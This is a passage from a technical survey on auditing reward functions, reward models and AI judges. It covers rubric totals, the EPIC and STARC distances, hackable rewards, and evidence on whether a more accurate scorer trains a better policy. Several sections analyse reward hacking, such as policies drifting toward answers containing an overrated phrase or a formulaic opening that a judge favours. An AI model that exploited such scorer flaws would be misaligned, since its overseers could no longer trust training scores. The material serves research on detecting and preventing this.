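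Grading without a rubric is also an imperfect reference. The judges rated conciseness separately, which may have made them less tolerant of long answers when rating overall quality. An auditor should therefore have experts read some of the disputed pairs and write down why they prefer one answer. If the experts keep mentioning something that no criterion covers, the rubric needs another criterion.

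A test with similar rubrics can miss the problem. In the run with the stronger judge, the policy's score on HealthBench rose until the last checkpoint, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. HealthBench has its own rubrics, written by physicians, but 76.1% of the weight in them is also on criteria that reward an answer for containing something.

### When the total is wrong

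Even when the criteria are complete and the verdicts are correct, the total can reward the wrong reply. Under the chest-pain rubric, a reply that asks about medication and names no diagnosis, but never advises emergency care, scores (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5. A reply that advises emergency care but asks nothing and names a diagnosis with certainty also scores 0.5. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this weakness in weighted sums, where meeting easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. To test for it, an auditor can rank several replies by the totals calculated from correct verdicts and ask an expert whether the order makes sense.

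Totals can also go wrong when one criterion depends on another, and Lv and colleagues propose a way to calculate the reward in that case. Suppose a judge gives a probability of 0.9 that a reply uses evidence well but only 0.3 that its facts are right. Their method keeps just a fraction of the credit for evidence when the facts are wrong, 0.2 for a strong dependency. The adjusted probability is

$$0.9 \times (0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.2) = 0.40$$

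With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy, this raised the average score on three benchmarks from 66.4 to 72.6. A stricter rule that removed all credit whenever the first criterion failed lowered the average to 64.0. One likely reason is that a single wrong verdict on that criterion then removes all the credit the answer deserved.

*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to correct the rubric before training begins, whereas *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step during training so that the policy doesn't keep training on the same list. Leaving out criteria may make a faulty one harder to exploit, but it can't add one that is missing from the rubric.

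## Comparing two reward functions without training a model

Benchmarks and labelled samples test a reward on particular outputs. More mathematical work measures how much two reward functions differ as a whole, without training a policy on either. Most of it concerns grid worlds and simulated robots, where an agent moves through a series of states and collects a reward for each move.

Training a policy on each reward would take a lot of compute, and, as with random rewards, a good result wouldn't prove that the reward was right. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who ranks three places A, B, C and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent correctly goes to A, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

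### Different numbers, same behaviour

Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work either. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but not which behaviour is best. If all the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the numbers but turns the best behaviour into the worst, as Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC*.

Potential-based shaping is a less obvious way to change the numbers and keep the behaviour. It gives each state $s$ a potential, $\Phi(s)$, and adds

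$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today.

Take a chain of three states called start, middle and goal. At each step the agent can stay or move forward, and it earns 1 for arriving at the goal. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9, and let the potential be 10 in the middle and 0 elsewhere.

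| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward | Either reward after EPIC's first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Start to middle | 0 | 9 | −0.23 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | −1 | −0.23 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | −9 | 0.47 |

The original and shaped rewards give the same total for each of three behaviours, even though the shaped reward gives −9 for the step that reaches the goal. Going straight to the goal earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 under the original reward and 9 + 0.9 × (−9) = 0.9 under the shaped one. Waiting one step in the middle lowers both totals to 0.81, and staying there forever earns 0 under both. After discounting, the potential added when the agent enters a state cancels the potential subtracted when it leaves. Over a long run, only the potential of the first state remains, and the agent can't affect that. Gleave and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Ng and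 colleagues that any other kind of addition changes the best behaviour for some reward and some environment.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), first removes the shaping from each reward and then measures correlation. The first step, canonicalization, replaces the reward $R(s,a,s')$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and reaching $s'$ with

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\,\bar{m}$$

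where $m(x)$ is the average reward for taking a random action in state $x$ and landing in a random state, and $\bar{m}$ is the average of $m(x)$ over randomly chosen states. A high potential in $s'$ raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount on average, so it cancels. The potential of $s$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes any constant.

In the chain, with all three states equally likely, the move from start to middle becomes 0 + 0.30 − 0.33 − 0.20 = −0.23 under the original reward and 9 − 6 − 3.33 + 0.10 = −0.23 under the shaped one. (The average includes impossible moves, and this calculation assumes that a jump from start to goal would also earn 1.)

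The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalized rewards over a chosen distribution of moves, the coverage distribution, and turns it into the Pearson distance:

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The raw rewards for the four moves in the table have a correlation of −0.79, but after canonicalization the correlation is 1, so the distance is 0.

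A small distance limits regret, which is the intended reward lost by following the best policy for the wrong reward. If the best policies for the two rewards never make any move more than $K$ times as often as the coverage distribution does, then

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the overall size of the intended reward. Suppose that size is 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the distance is 0.01. The bound is then 16 if $K$ is 1, but 1,600 if $K$ is 100. If each reward lies between −1 and 1, no two policies can differ by more than 200, so the second bound says nothing. The guarantee is only as good as the coverage.

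Gleave and colleagues tested EPIC on a maze in which the agent has to go around a wall. They measured each reward's distance from the true reward, then trained policies to see whether the distance predicted the policies' returns. Returns closer to zero are better, and training on the true reward gave a return of −5.19.

| Reward | Distance, random moves | Distance, random and expert moves | True return after training |
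|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 |
| Learned by an adversarial method, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned by an adversarial method, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
| "Mirage", designed to fool the distance | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned rewards, the distance predicted the outcome well, including in a second maze with the wall moved.

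### What STARC adds

EPIC ignores how the environment works, so it can compare rewards for environments nobody has seen yet, but it also counts impossible moves. Suppose two rewards for the chain differ on every possible move and order the agent's real options in opposite ways, but both give 1,000 for an impossible jump from start to goal. If the coverage distribution includes that jump, EPIC puts the two rewards close together. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that canonicalization also evaluates a learned reward on moves unlike any in its training data, where its values are unreliable.

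STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that use the environment's transition probabilities. Its canonicalization removes shaping and averages the reward over an action's possible next states. For example, if an action leads to heads or tails with equal chance, a reward of 1 for either outcome becomes the same as a reward of 2 for heads and 0 for tails. STARC then divides each reward by its size and measures the distance between the results.

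Skalse and colleagues prove that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order, not only the best ones. They also prove an upper bound on regret. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected total that policy $\pi$ earns under reward 1. If reward 2 rates $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U\,\left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

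for some constant $U$. A matching lower bound shows that if the distance is large, some pair of policies exists for which trusting reward 2 is costly. EPIC has neither guarantee in this form. However, the theorems assume finitely many states and actions, and they establish that the constants exist, not that they are small, so they don't supply a pass mark.

In 49,152 comparisons of random rewards in small artificial environments, STARC's correlation with regret was 0.856, against 0.778 for EPIC. Estimating STARC from samples in a larger environment worked less well. For a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped copy, which should have been 0, and 1.71 for the exact opposite, which should have been 2. For a random reward it was 1.38, close to the 1.41 expected for unrelated rewards. The estimates were in the right order, but sampling noise seems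 to pull them all towards 1.41.

### Ranking policies without a true reward

EPIC and STARC both need a second reward function to treat as correct. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), needs only human preferences between courses of action. It uses a version of Kendall's tau to measure how closely a reward function's ranking of those courses of action matches the human ranking. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) found that the coefficient reliably predicted success after training only when the set of preferences was large enough.

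*Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, which gets more information from each comparison. The method starts with pairs of recorded runs, one preferred and one rejected. It estimates the value of each action from the preferred runs and trains a policy to imitate the rejected ones. It then improves that policy in small steps towards expert behaviour, which produces a series of policies in a known order. The auditor runs these policies, totals the candidate reward for each, and computes the rank correlation between the totals and the known order. This requires training, but only once and never on the reward under test.

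Wang and colleagues tested the coefficient on DoorKey, a grid world where an agent must fetch a key and open a door to reach a goal, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot.

| Reward | Pairwise coefficient, both tasks | New coefficient, DoorKey | New coefficient, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
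| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1.00 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

The pairwise coefficient did not distinguish the first four rewards, because all of them gave higher rewards to the expert's runs than to the mediocre ones. The intermediate policies made the comparison harder and revealed the differences.

The method assumes that the preferred runs come from an optimal expert. In the tests, these runs came from agents trained on the true reward, so the experiment doesn't show how the coefficient performs with human demonstrations, which are rarely optimal. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a high score is evidence that a reward is sound only in situations that the recorded runs cover.

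### Low average error, high regret

The maze reward called Mirage matches the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot and an expert has no reason to go there, so the measured distance between the two rewards was only 0.017 on random moves and 0.00005 on expert moves. A policy trained on Mirage found the spot and did about as badly as one trained on the worst learned reward. Only a mixture of random and expert moves, which often got round the wall and then strayed, revealed the problem.

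The same thing can happen with text. Suppose 60% of a policy's answers to a prompt are right, 39.9% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 0.1% are wrong but contain a phrase that the reward model overrates. The intended reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. The reward model gives the same scores, except that it gives 5 to the rare answers with the phrase. Its mean squared error is 0.001 × 25, or 0.025, and its correlation with the intended reward is 0.95. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would score the right one higher 99.75% of the time. An auditor who read 1,000 random answers would have a 37% chance of seeing none of the rare ones.

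Training often includes a penalty, with strength $\beta$, for moving away from the original policy. Under this penalty, the best policy's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this exponential tilting. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the original to increase reward.

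| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Right answers | Rare answers | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 0.1% | 0.61 |
| 1 | 75% | 7% | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 17% | 82% | 4.27 |
| 0.25 | 0.01% | 99.99% | 5.00 |

Light optimization helps because it makes right answers more common relative to ordinary wrong ones. With further optimization, the learned reward keeps rising, but nearly all the right answers disappear.

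How much an error matters depends on how much more common training makes the answer. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the trained policy's answers is at most $\sqrt{C}$ times the root-mean-square error on the original ones, where $C$ is the average squared ratio of new to old probabilities over the original answers. For a policy that gives only the rare answer, $C$ is 1,000 and the mean squared error on the original answers is 0.025, so the limit is $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.025} = 5$, which is exactly the error on that answer. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses a coefficient like $C$ to bound the error after training. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses lower bounds to show that, for methods that choose among a model's samples, a low average error isn't enough without adequate coverage of good answers.

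More coverage doesn't help if the learner misinterprets its data. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an environment in which the learned reward fits its data as well as possible but equals each state's long-run value plus a constant, instead of the state's immediate reward. Optimizing this learned reward gives an average true reward of −1, whereas the best policy earns 0.75 with one choice of the example's parameters.

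### Hackable rewards

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A reward of 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot never chooses at random, because this reward sometimes scores two policies equally when the owner prefers one, but never reverses the owner's preference.

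This no longer holds if the robot can choose at random. Always cleaning the attic earns 1 from both rewards. A 90% chance of cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0.9 from the robot's reward but is worth 1.8 to the owner, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may choose at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them rates all policies the same. Making the rewards nearly equivalent doesn't guarantee unhackability, and neither does considering only policies that are nearly optimal or nearly deterministic. But if the list of policies is finite, a reward always has non-trivial unhackable partners.

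The researchers acknowledge that this definition is strict. It counts a reversal even if the loss in true reward is tiny or training would never reach it, so an auditor learns very little from finding that a reward is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) introduced a more useful definition, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. A reward that correlates with the true one on a reference policy's behaviour is hackable if optimizing it produces a policy worse than the reference. The reward model with the overrated phrase meets this definition despite its correlation of 0.95.

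### What carries over to language models

When a reward scores only whole answers, each answer is in effect a single step. Shaping can then only add the same amount to every answer to a prompt, and GRPO's baseline removes that amount. An auditor can therefore canonicalize two such rewards by subtracting each prompt's average score before correlating them. Shaping matters more for process reward models, because two of them can score individual steps very differently and still favour the same solutions.

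Ignoring scale is less safe. Under the penalty in the phrase example, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1, doubling the rewards raises the share of rare answers from 7% to 82%, but EPIC and STARC would both give a distance of 0 between the original and doubled rewards. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) describes the underlying relation, in which differences in reward determine the ratios between new and old probabilities. A change of scale mostly cancels out in GRPO, because it divides by the group's standard deviation.

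The regret bounds don't give usable numbers for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ possible answers of 100 tokens, and no sample can cover them evenly. The maze experiment suggests that a workable substitute is to measure the correlation on a mixture of ordinary answers, expert answers and answers from a short training run.

Nobody can write down the true reward for an essay, so the comparison needs a substitute. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models that are close to each other and trusting the larger groups, but reward models with similar training data may make the same mistakes. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels and treated each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. This let them measure regret, which accuracy predicted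 only loosely in their experiments. The method doesn't show how far any of the ten models is from what people want.

The hackability theorem doesn't strictly apply to language models either. It requires a set of policies that includes every small variation on at least one policy, and a network with billions of parameters can represent only a small fraction of the possible policies over $10^{470}$ answers. Skalse and colleagues show that only some of these restricted sets allow unhackable rewards. There is no known test for whether a given model's set does.

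## Whether higher agreement gives a better trained model

We can't tell from the regret theorems how much better a language model will become if its reward model agrees with people 85% of the time instead of 80%. Researchers have tried to find out by training policies on many scorers and checking whether the scorers with higher agreement produce better policies.

### Early evidence

Frick, Li and colleagues built PPE in 2024 to find out which reward model metric best predicts the result of training. They trained language models on several reward models, had people vote on the trained models' answers, and correlated the votes with 12 metrics calculated for the reward models. People's votes are a better standard than another model's ratings, but collecting them and training the models are both expensive. With 12 metrics and only a few trained models, one metric could easily show the strongest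 correlation by chance.

Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for the true reward instead of human votes so that they could make more comparisons. They tested nine reward models against each of ten stand-ins, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they trained one policy on the reward model and another on the stand-in, scored both with the stand-in, and divided the first policy's gain by the second's. If the gains were 3 and 4 points, the result was 0.75.

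The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for training with PPO. Wen and colleagues also recorded how the policy from the most accurate reward model ranked among the nine, and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks. The average would be 1 if that policy always came first and 0.5 if it always came second. It was 0.63 for best-of-N and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for a reward model picked at random. Accuracy was a useful guide, but reward models with similar accuracy could produce quite different policies.

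The link may be weaker in practice, because these reward models differed only in the share of training labels that Wen and colleagues flipped at random. Real reward models also differ in their base models and data, so they make different kinds of mistakes. On the other hand, PPO ran without a penalty for moving away from the original policy, which may have made its results harder to predict than usual.

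Measuring accuracy with five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to between 0.65 and 0.69 on most measures. Calibration error hardly predicted the result, with a correlation of 0.06. For PPO, the most informative pairs compared a very good answer with a middling one, probably because PPO moves the policy towards answers with high rewards. For best-of-N, comparing middling answers with poor ones was more informative.

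Using only the policy's own answers didn't reliably improve the prediction. It raised the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65 for PPO but lowered it from 0.75 to 0.64 for best-of-N. An auditor still needs the policy's answers to estimate how often a reward will be wrong in training, but that is a different task from ranking reward models.

### Strong prediction for best-of-N, weak for PPO

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model performs in both uses. For best-of-N, Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between a reward model's average RewardBench 2 score and the test scores of its selected answers was 0.87.

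They then trained Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 of the reward models in separate runs, and averaged each trained model's scores on nine tests. Before this training, its average was 54.1. The table shows five of the 17. The last two columns come from different sets of tests, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reward model built from | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
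|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu only | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, with preferences flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark did identify reward models that were bad for training. The three trained on flipped preferences scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1, and the policies trained with them scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0. But nine reward models with benchmark scores between 49.8 and 68.7 produced policies that scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the best of these policies came from a reward model that scored 55.6.

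Reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the top benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 answers, yet PPO with them improved the policy by at most 2.3 points. Malik and colleagues attribute this to lineage, the sequence of training stages that produced a model. The policy and these reward models share a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, but their later training differed. Changing the penalty strength didn't remove the gap. Reward models that shared the policy's lineage also did worse if their preference data came from different prompts than those used in PPO, as in the Skywork-only row.

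PPE's human-preference test had the same problem. The three Llama-based reward models scored between 63.2% and 63.5% on it, as high as any of the nine good ones. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own reward model with a leading model's recipe, starting from a model in their policy's lineage, instead of downloading the leading one. The experiment doesn't show why lineage matters, and it covers only one policy. Malik and colleagues also left out reward models from more distant families, because using one with a different tokenizer is complicated.

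### Accurate rankings with small gaps

Accuracy depends only on how a scorer ranks answers, but the size of a training update also depends on the gaps between their scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training extremely slow if it gives nearly equal scores to all the answers a policy is likely to write.

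They measure these gaps by reward variance, which is the variance of the scores of answers sampled from the policy. To raise the expected reward by a given amount, whether the learned reward or the true one, training takes a time $t$ of at least

$$t \ge C\left(\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]\right]\right)^{-1/3}$$

where the expectation is over training prompts $x$, the answers $y$ come from the initial policy $\pi$, and $C$ doesn't depend on the reward model. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. The proof shows that a small variance makes the gradient small, and that the gradient also can't grow quickly as training goes on.

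Suppose a policy gives one of three answers to a question, each a third of the time. Reward model P ranks the answers perfectly but gives them similar scores. Reward model Q spaces the scores widely but ranks a confusing answer below a wrong one, so its pairwise accuracy is only 67%.

| Answer | Intended reward | Score from P | P's score minus average | Score from Q | Q's score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
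| Correct and clear | 1 | 0.52 | +0.01 | 0.9 | +0.5 |
| Correct but confusing | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Wrong | 0 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

If the updates use the scores minus their average, and the policy has a separate parameter for each answer, the intended reward at first rises 35 times as fast with Q as with P. Q's mistake does little harm because Q still scores the best answer far above the others. If Q had given 0.9 to the wrong answer instead, the large gaps between its scores would have made the policy worse just as quickly.

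Multiplying all of P's scores by a constant may not solve the problem. Even on a common scale, which Razin and colleagues used to compare their reward models, P may use most of its range on answers that this policy hardly ever writes, such as gibberish, and barely separate the ones it does write. P's scores would vary much more for a policy that often wrote gibberish. Reward variance therefore depends on both the reward model and the policy, and Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy being trained. This could explain the effect of lineage on PPO, but Malik and colleagues didn't measure reward variance, so the explanation remains untested.

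Razin and colleagues also tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a published reward model standing in for the true reward. One scorer ranked answers exactly as the true reward did but compressed the gaps between their scores, so it had 100% accuracy and a reward variance of 0.11. Training on this scorer raised the true reward much more slowly than training on learned reward models that had variances of up to 0.63 but correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's answers. Early in training, using a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training on the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

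After one pass through the training prompts, the increase in the true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and overall accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of scorers. The negative correlation is probably due largely to the compressed scorer, which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow to train with.

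### What normalization changes

The theorem applies to updates that use the raw scores, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If a group contains each of the three answers once, P's scores become advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22, while Q's become +1.40, −0.84 and −0.56. The intended reward now rises about 25% faster with P, the accurate reward model, than with Q.

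*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) describes a case in which this division cancelled a bonus that developers had added to the reward. They were using GRPO to train AI judges and wanted to encourage verdicts that didn't depend on the order of the answers. The bonus doubled the reward for every correct verdict in a group, but GRPO divided the doubling out, so the bonus had almost no effect on training.

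Normalization enlarges random errors and biases along with real differences in quality, so small gaps can still cause problems. If P's scores also varied at random by 0.02, most of the advantage that GRPO calculated would be noise. Rescaling also can't separate two answers that get exactly the same score. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also hold for GRPO in practice, although their proof doesn't include the division.

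### Ratings, verdicts and ties

Ties are common when an AI judge gives true-or-false verdicts on a short rubric, because many answers meet the same number of criteria. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measure ties by the tie rate, the share of pairs of answers in a group that get the same reward. In their example, six of the eight answers in a group get 0.8, one gets 0.6 and one gets 0. The six tied answers form 15 of the group's 28 pairs, so the tie rate is 53.6%. The policy can still learn from this group under GRPO, because it gives the six tied answers an advantage of +0.47 each and the other two −0.28 and −2.56. But GRPO reinforces the six equally, even if one is excellent and another barely adequate. A separate measure counts the groups in which all eight rewards are equal, from which the policy learns nothing.

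Zhang and colleagues compared true-or-false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10 on each criterion. They trained two small policies, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Qwen3-1.7B, on medical and scientific questions, with either Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct or the stronger GPT-OSS-20B as judge. GPT-OSS-120B then graded each trained policy on two tests in its subject, which gave 16 comparisons.

Policies trained with ratings had the higher average score in 10 of the 16. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight combinations of policy, judge and subject, but they didn't make the judges consistently more accurate:

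| Training judge | Effect of ratings on accuracy | Comparisons in which ratings gave the better policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Higher in 3 of 4 settings | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Lower in all 4 settings | 7 of 8 |

So ratings mostly helped with the judge whose accuracy they lowered, but mostly didn't help with the one whose accuracy they raised. However, the accuracy figures for verdicts and ratings aren't strictly comparable. For verdicts, Zhang and colleagues counted matches with the majority of three stronger models. For ratings, they measured the distance from those models' average, so a judge that rated an answer 8 when the average was 9 scored 0.9. This difference may explain some of the changes in accuracy.

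Ten wins out of 16 is also weak evidence that ratings are better. If the format made no difference and the comparisons were independent, ratings would win at least ten about 23% of the time. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since each trained policy supplied two scores. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is stronger, but the final grader comes from the same model family, so the comparison is worth repeating with an unrelated grader.

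Fewer ties may not be the reason ratings helped. In another comparison, Zhang and colleagues had the judge give its verdict before its explanation instead of after. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as judge, this raised the tie rate in all four settings, in one case from 36.3% to 43.7%, yet all eight test scores improved. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's faulty explanation can lead it to a wrong verdict. A low tie rate therefore doesn't guarantee a good reward, because a judge can also separate answers for the wrong reasons.

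In a third comparison, lower accuracy mostly went with worse training results. Judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, raised the tie rate in seven, and gave the better policy in only six of 16 comparisons. When the policy was worse, the difference was often small. In the worst case, the tie rate rose from 26.3% to 63.6%, and the policy's scores on the two science tests fell from 0.558 to 0.547 and from 0.516 to 0.494.

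### Judges that reason and judges that only answer

Raychev and colleagues found a clearer reversal in creative writing. They trained a large judge, Qwen3-32B, on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. This judge served as the reference for the rest of the experiment. They used it to relabel other pairs of stories, then trained smaller Qwen3 judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its labels. Some of these smaller judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict.

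On human-written stories, the judges that reasoned agreed with the reference more often than those that didn't, at every size. Raychev and colleagues then used both kinds of judge to train policies. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose between them, and an update made the preferred story more likely relative to the other. Every ten steps, the reference compared the policy's stories with those from other runs and other points in training, which gave each version of the policy an Elo rating.

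The table shows how much higher the peak rating was with a judge that only answered. The lead averaged 126 Elo points over the eight settings, which corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons.

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead with the answer-only judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 | 104 to 239 |
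| 4B | 4B | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate judge gave the higher peak in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval excludes zero. The intervals cover only the uncertainty from the stored comparisons. Each policy came from a single training run, so the true uncertainty is larger.

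More training could also make a judge agree more often with the reference but train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a reasoning judge at several points during its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 agreed with the reference 79.2% of the time and gave a better policy than the version from step 300, which agreed 82.3% of the time.

These results don't show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the reference's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned through GRPO, so either the training method or the reasoning could explain the difference. The judges also differed in which pairs of stories counted, because a pair was discarded if a judge's verdicts for its two orders cancelled out.

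The reference judge is another weakness. It agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and nobody checked its verdicts on the policies' stories against human opinion. It was also an answer-only Qwen3 judge, so it may have shared some preferences with the smaller answer-only judges. A larger Qwen3 model compared 80 pairs of stories from the best versions of the policies and chose the story from the answer-only run in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only version opened with the same line, which suggests that the high ratings partly reflect a formula that happened to score well with the reference.

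The case against relying on agreement is still fairly strong, because the same reference supplied both the accuracy figures and the final ratings. If a judge can agree more with the reference on fixed stories and still produce a policy that the reference rates lower, accuracy on fixed data isn't enough to choose between two good judges.

### Using agreement to choose a scorer

Agreement is most useful for ruling out bad scorers. Reward models with very low scores on RewardBench 2 produced poor policies, and judges that were at most 81% accurate on VerifyBench made a policy worse. These results don't give a single cutoff, because the measures and tasks differ. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, a score of 49.8 out of 100 was good enough for PPO.

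It is also a reasonable basis for choosing a scorer for best-of-N. The policy doesn't change, so the scorer only has to rank the best answer first, however small its lead. P would always pick the clear, correct answer from the earlier example. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this use. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, answers chosen by a judge beat a single answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain rose from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. However, the judge and the final grader used the same rubrics, so these gains don't rule out faults in the rubrics.

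To choose among scorers that pass the first screening, a developer can have each one score several of the policy's answers to the same prompts. The tie rate and the spread of scores for each prompt are easy to measure because they need no labels. They can show that a scorer barely separates the answers, but not that it ranks them wrongly, so the developer also needs trusted labels for some of the same answers. The developer should then use each remaining scorer in a short training run that starts from the policy they intend to train, with more than one random seed if possible, and grade the results with a reference kept out of training. Razin and colleagues' theory and the effect of lineage both suggest that results from another policy may not carry over.

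## Which reward errors damage training

Two scorers with the same error rates can train very different policies if they get different outputs wrong. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if something else about the prompt or answer, such as the answer's notation or a particular word, makes it more likely. Random errors mostly slow training, while systematic errors can stall it or make the policy worse, especially if they are false positives that the policy can learn to trigger.

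### Why random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers with probability $a$ and rejects right ones with probability $b$, and a share $q$ of the policy's answers to a prompt are right. A right answer earns $1-b$ on average and a wrong one earns $a$, so the average reward is $q(1-b)+(1-q)a$. Subtracting that average, as GRPO does, leaves

$$\text{right: } (1-q)(1-a-b) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } -q\,(1-a-b)$$

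A perfect checker would give $1-q$ and $-q$. Random errors multiply both by $1-a-b$, which is J.

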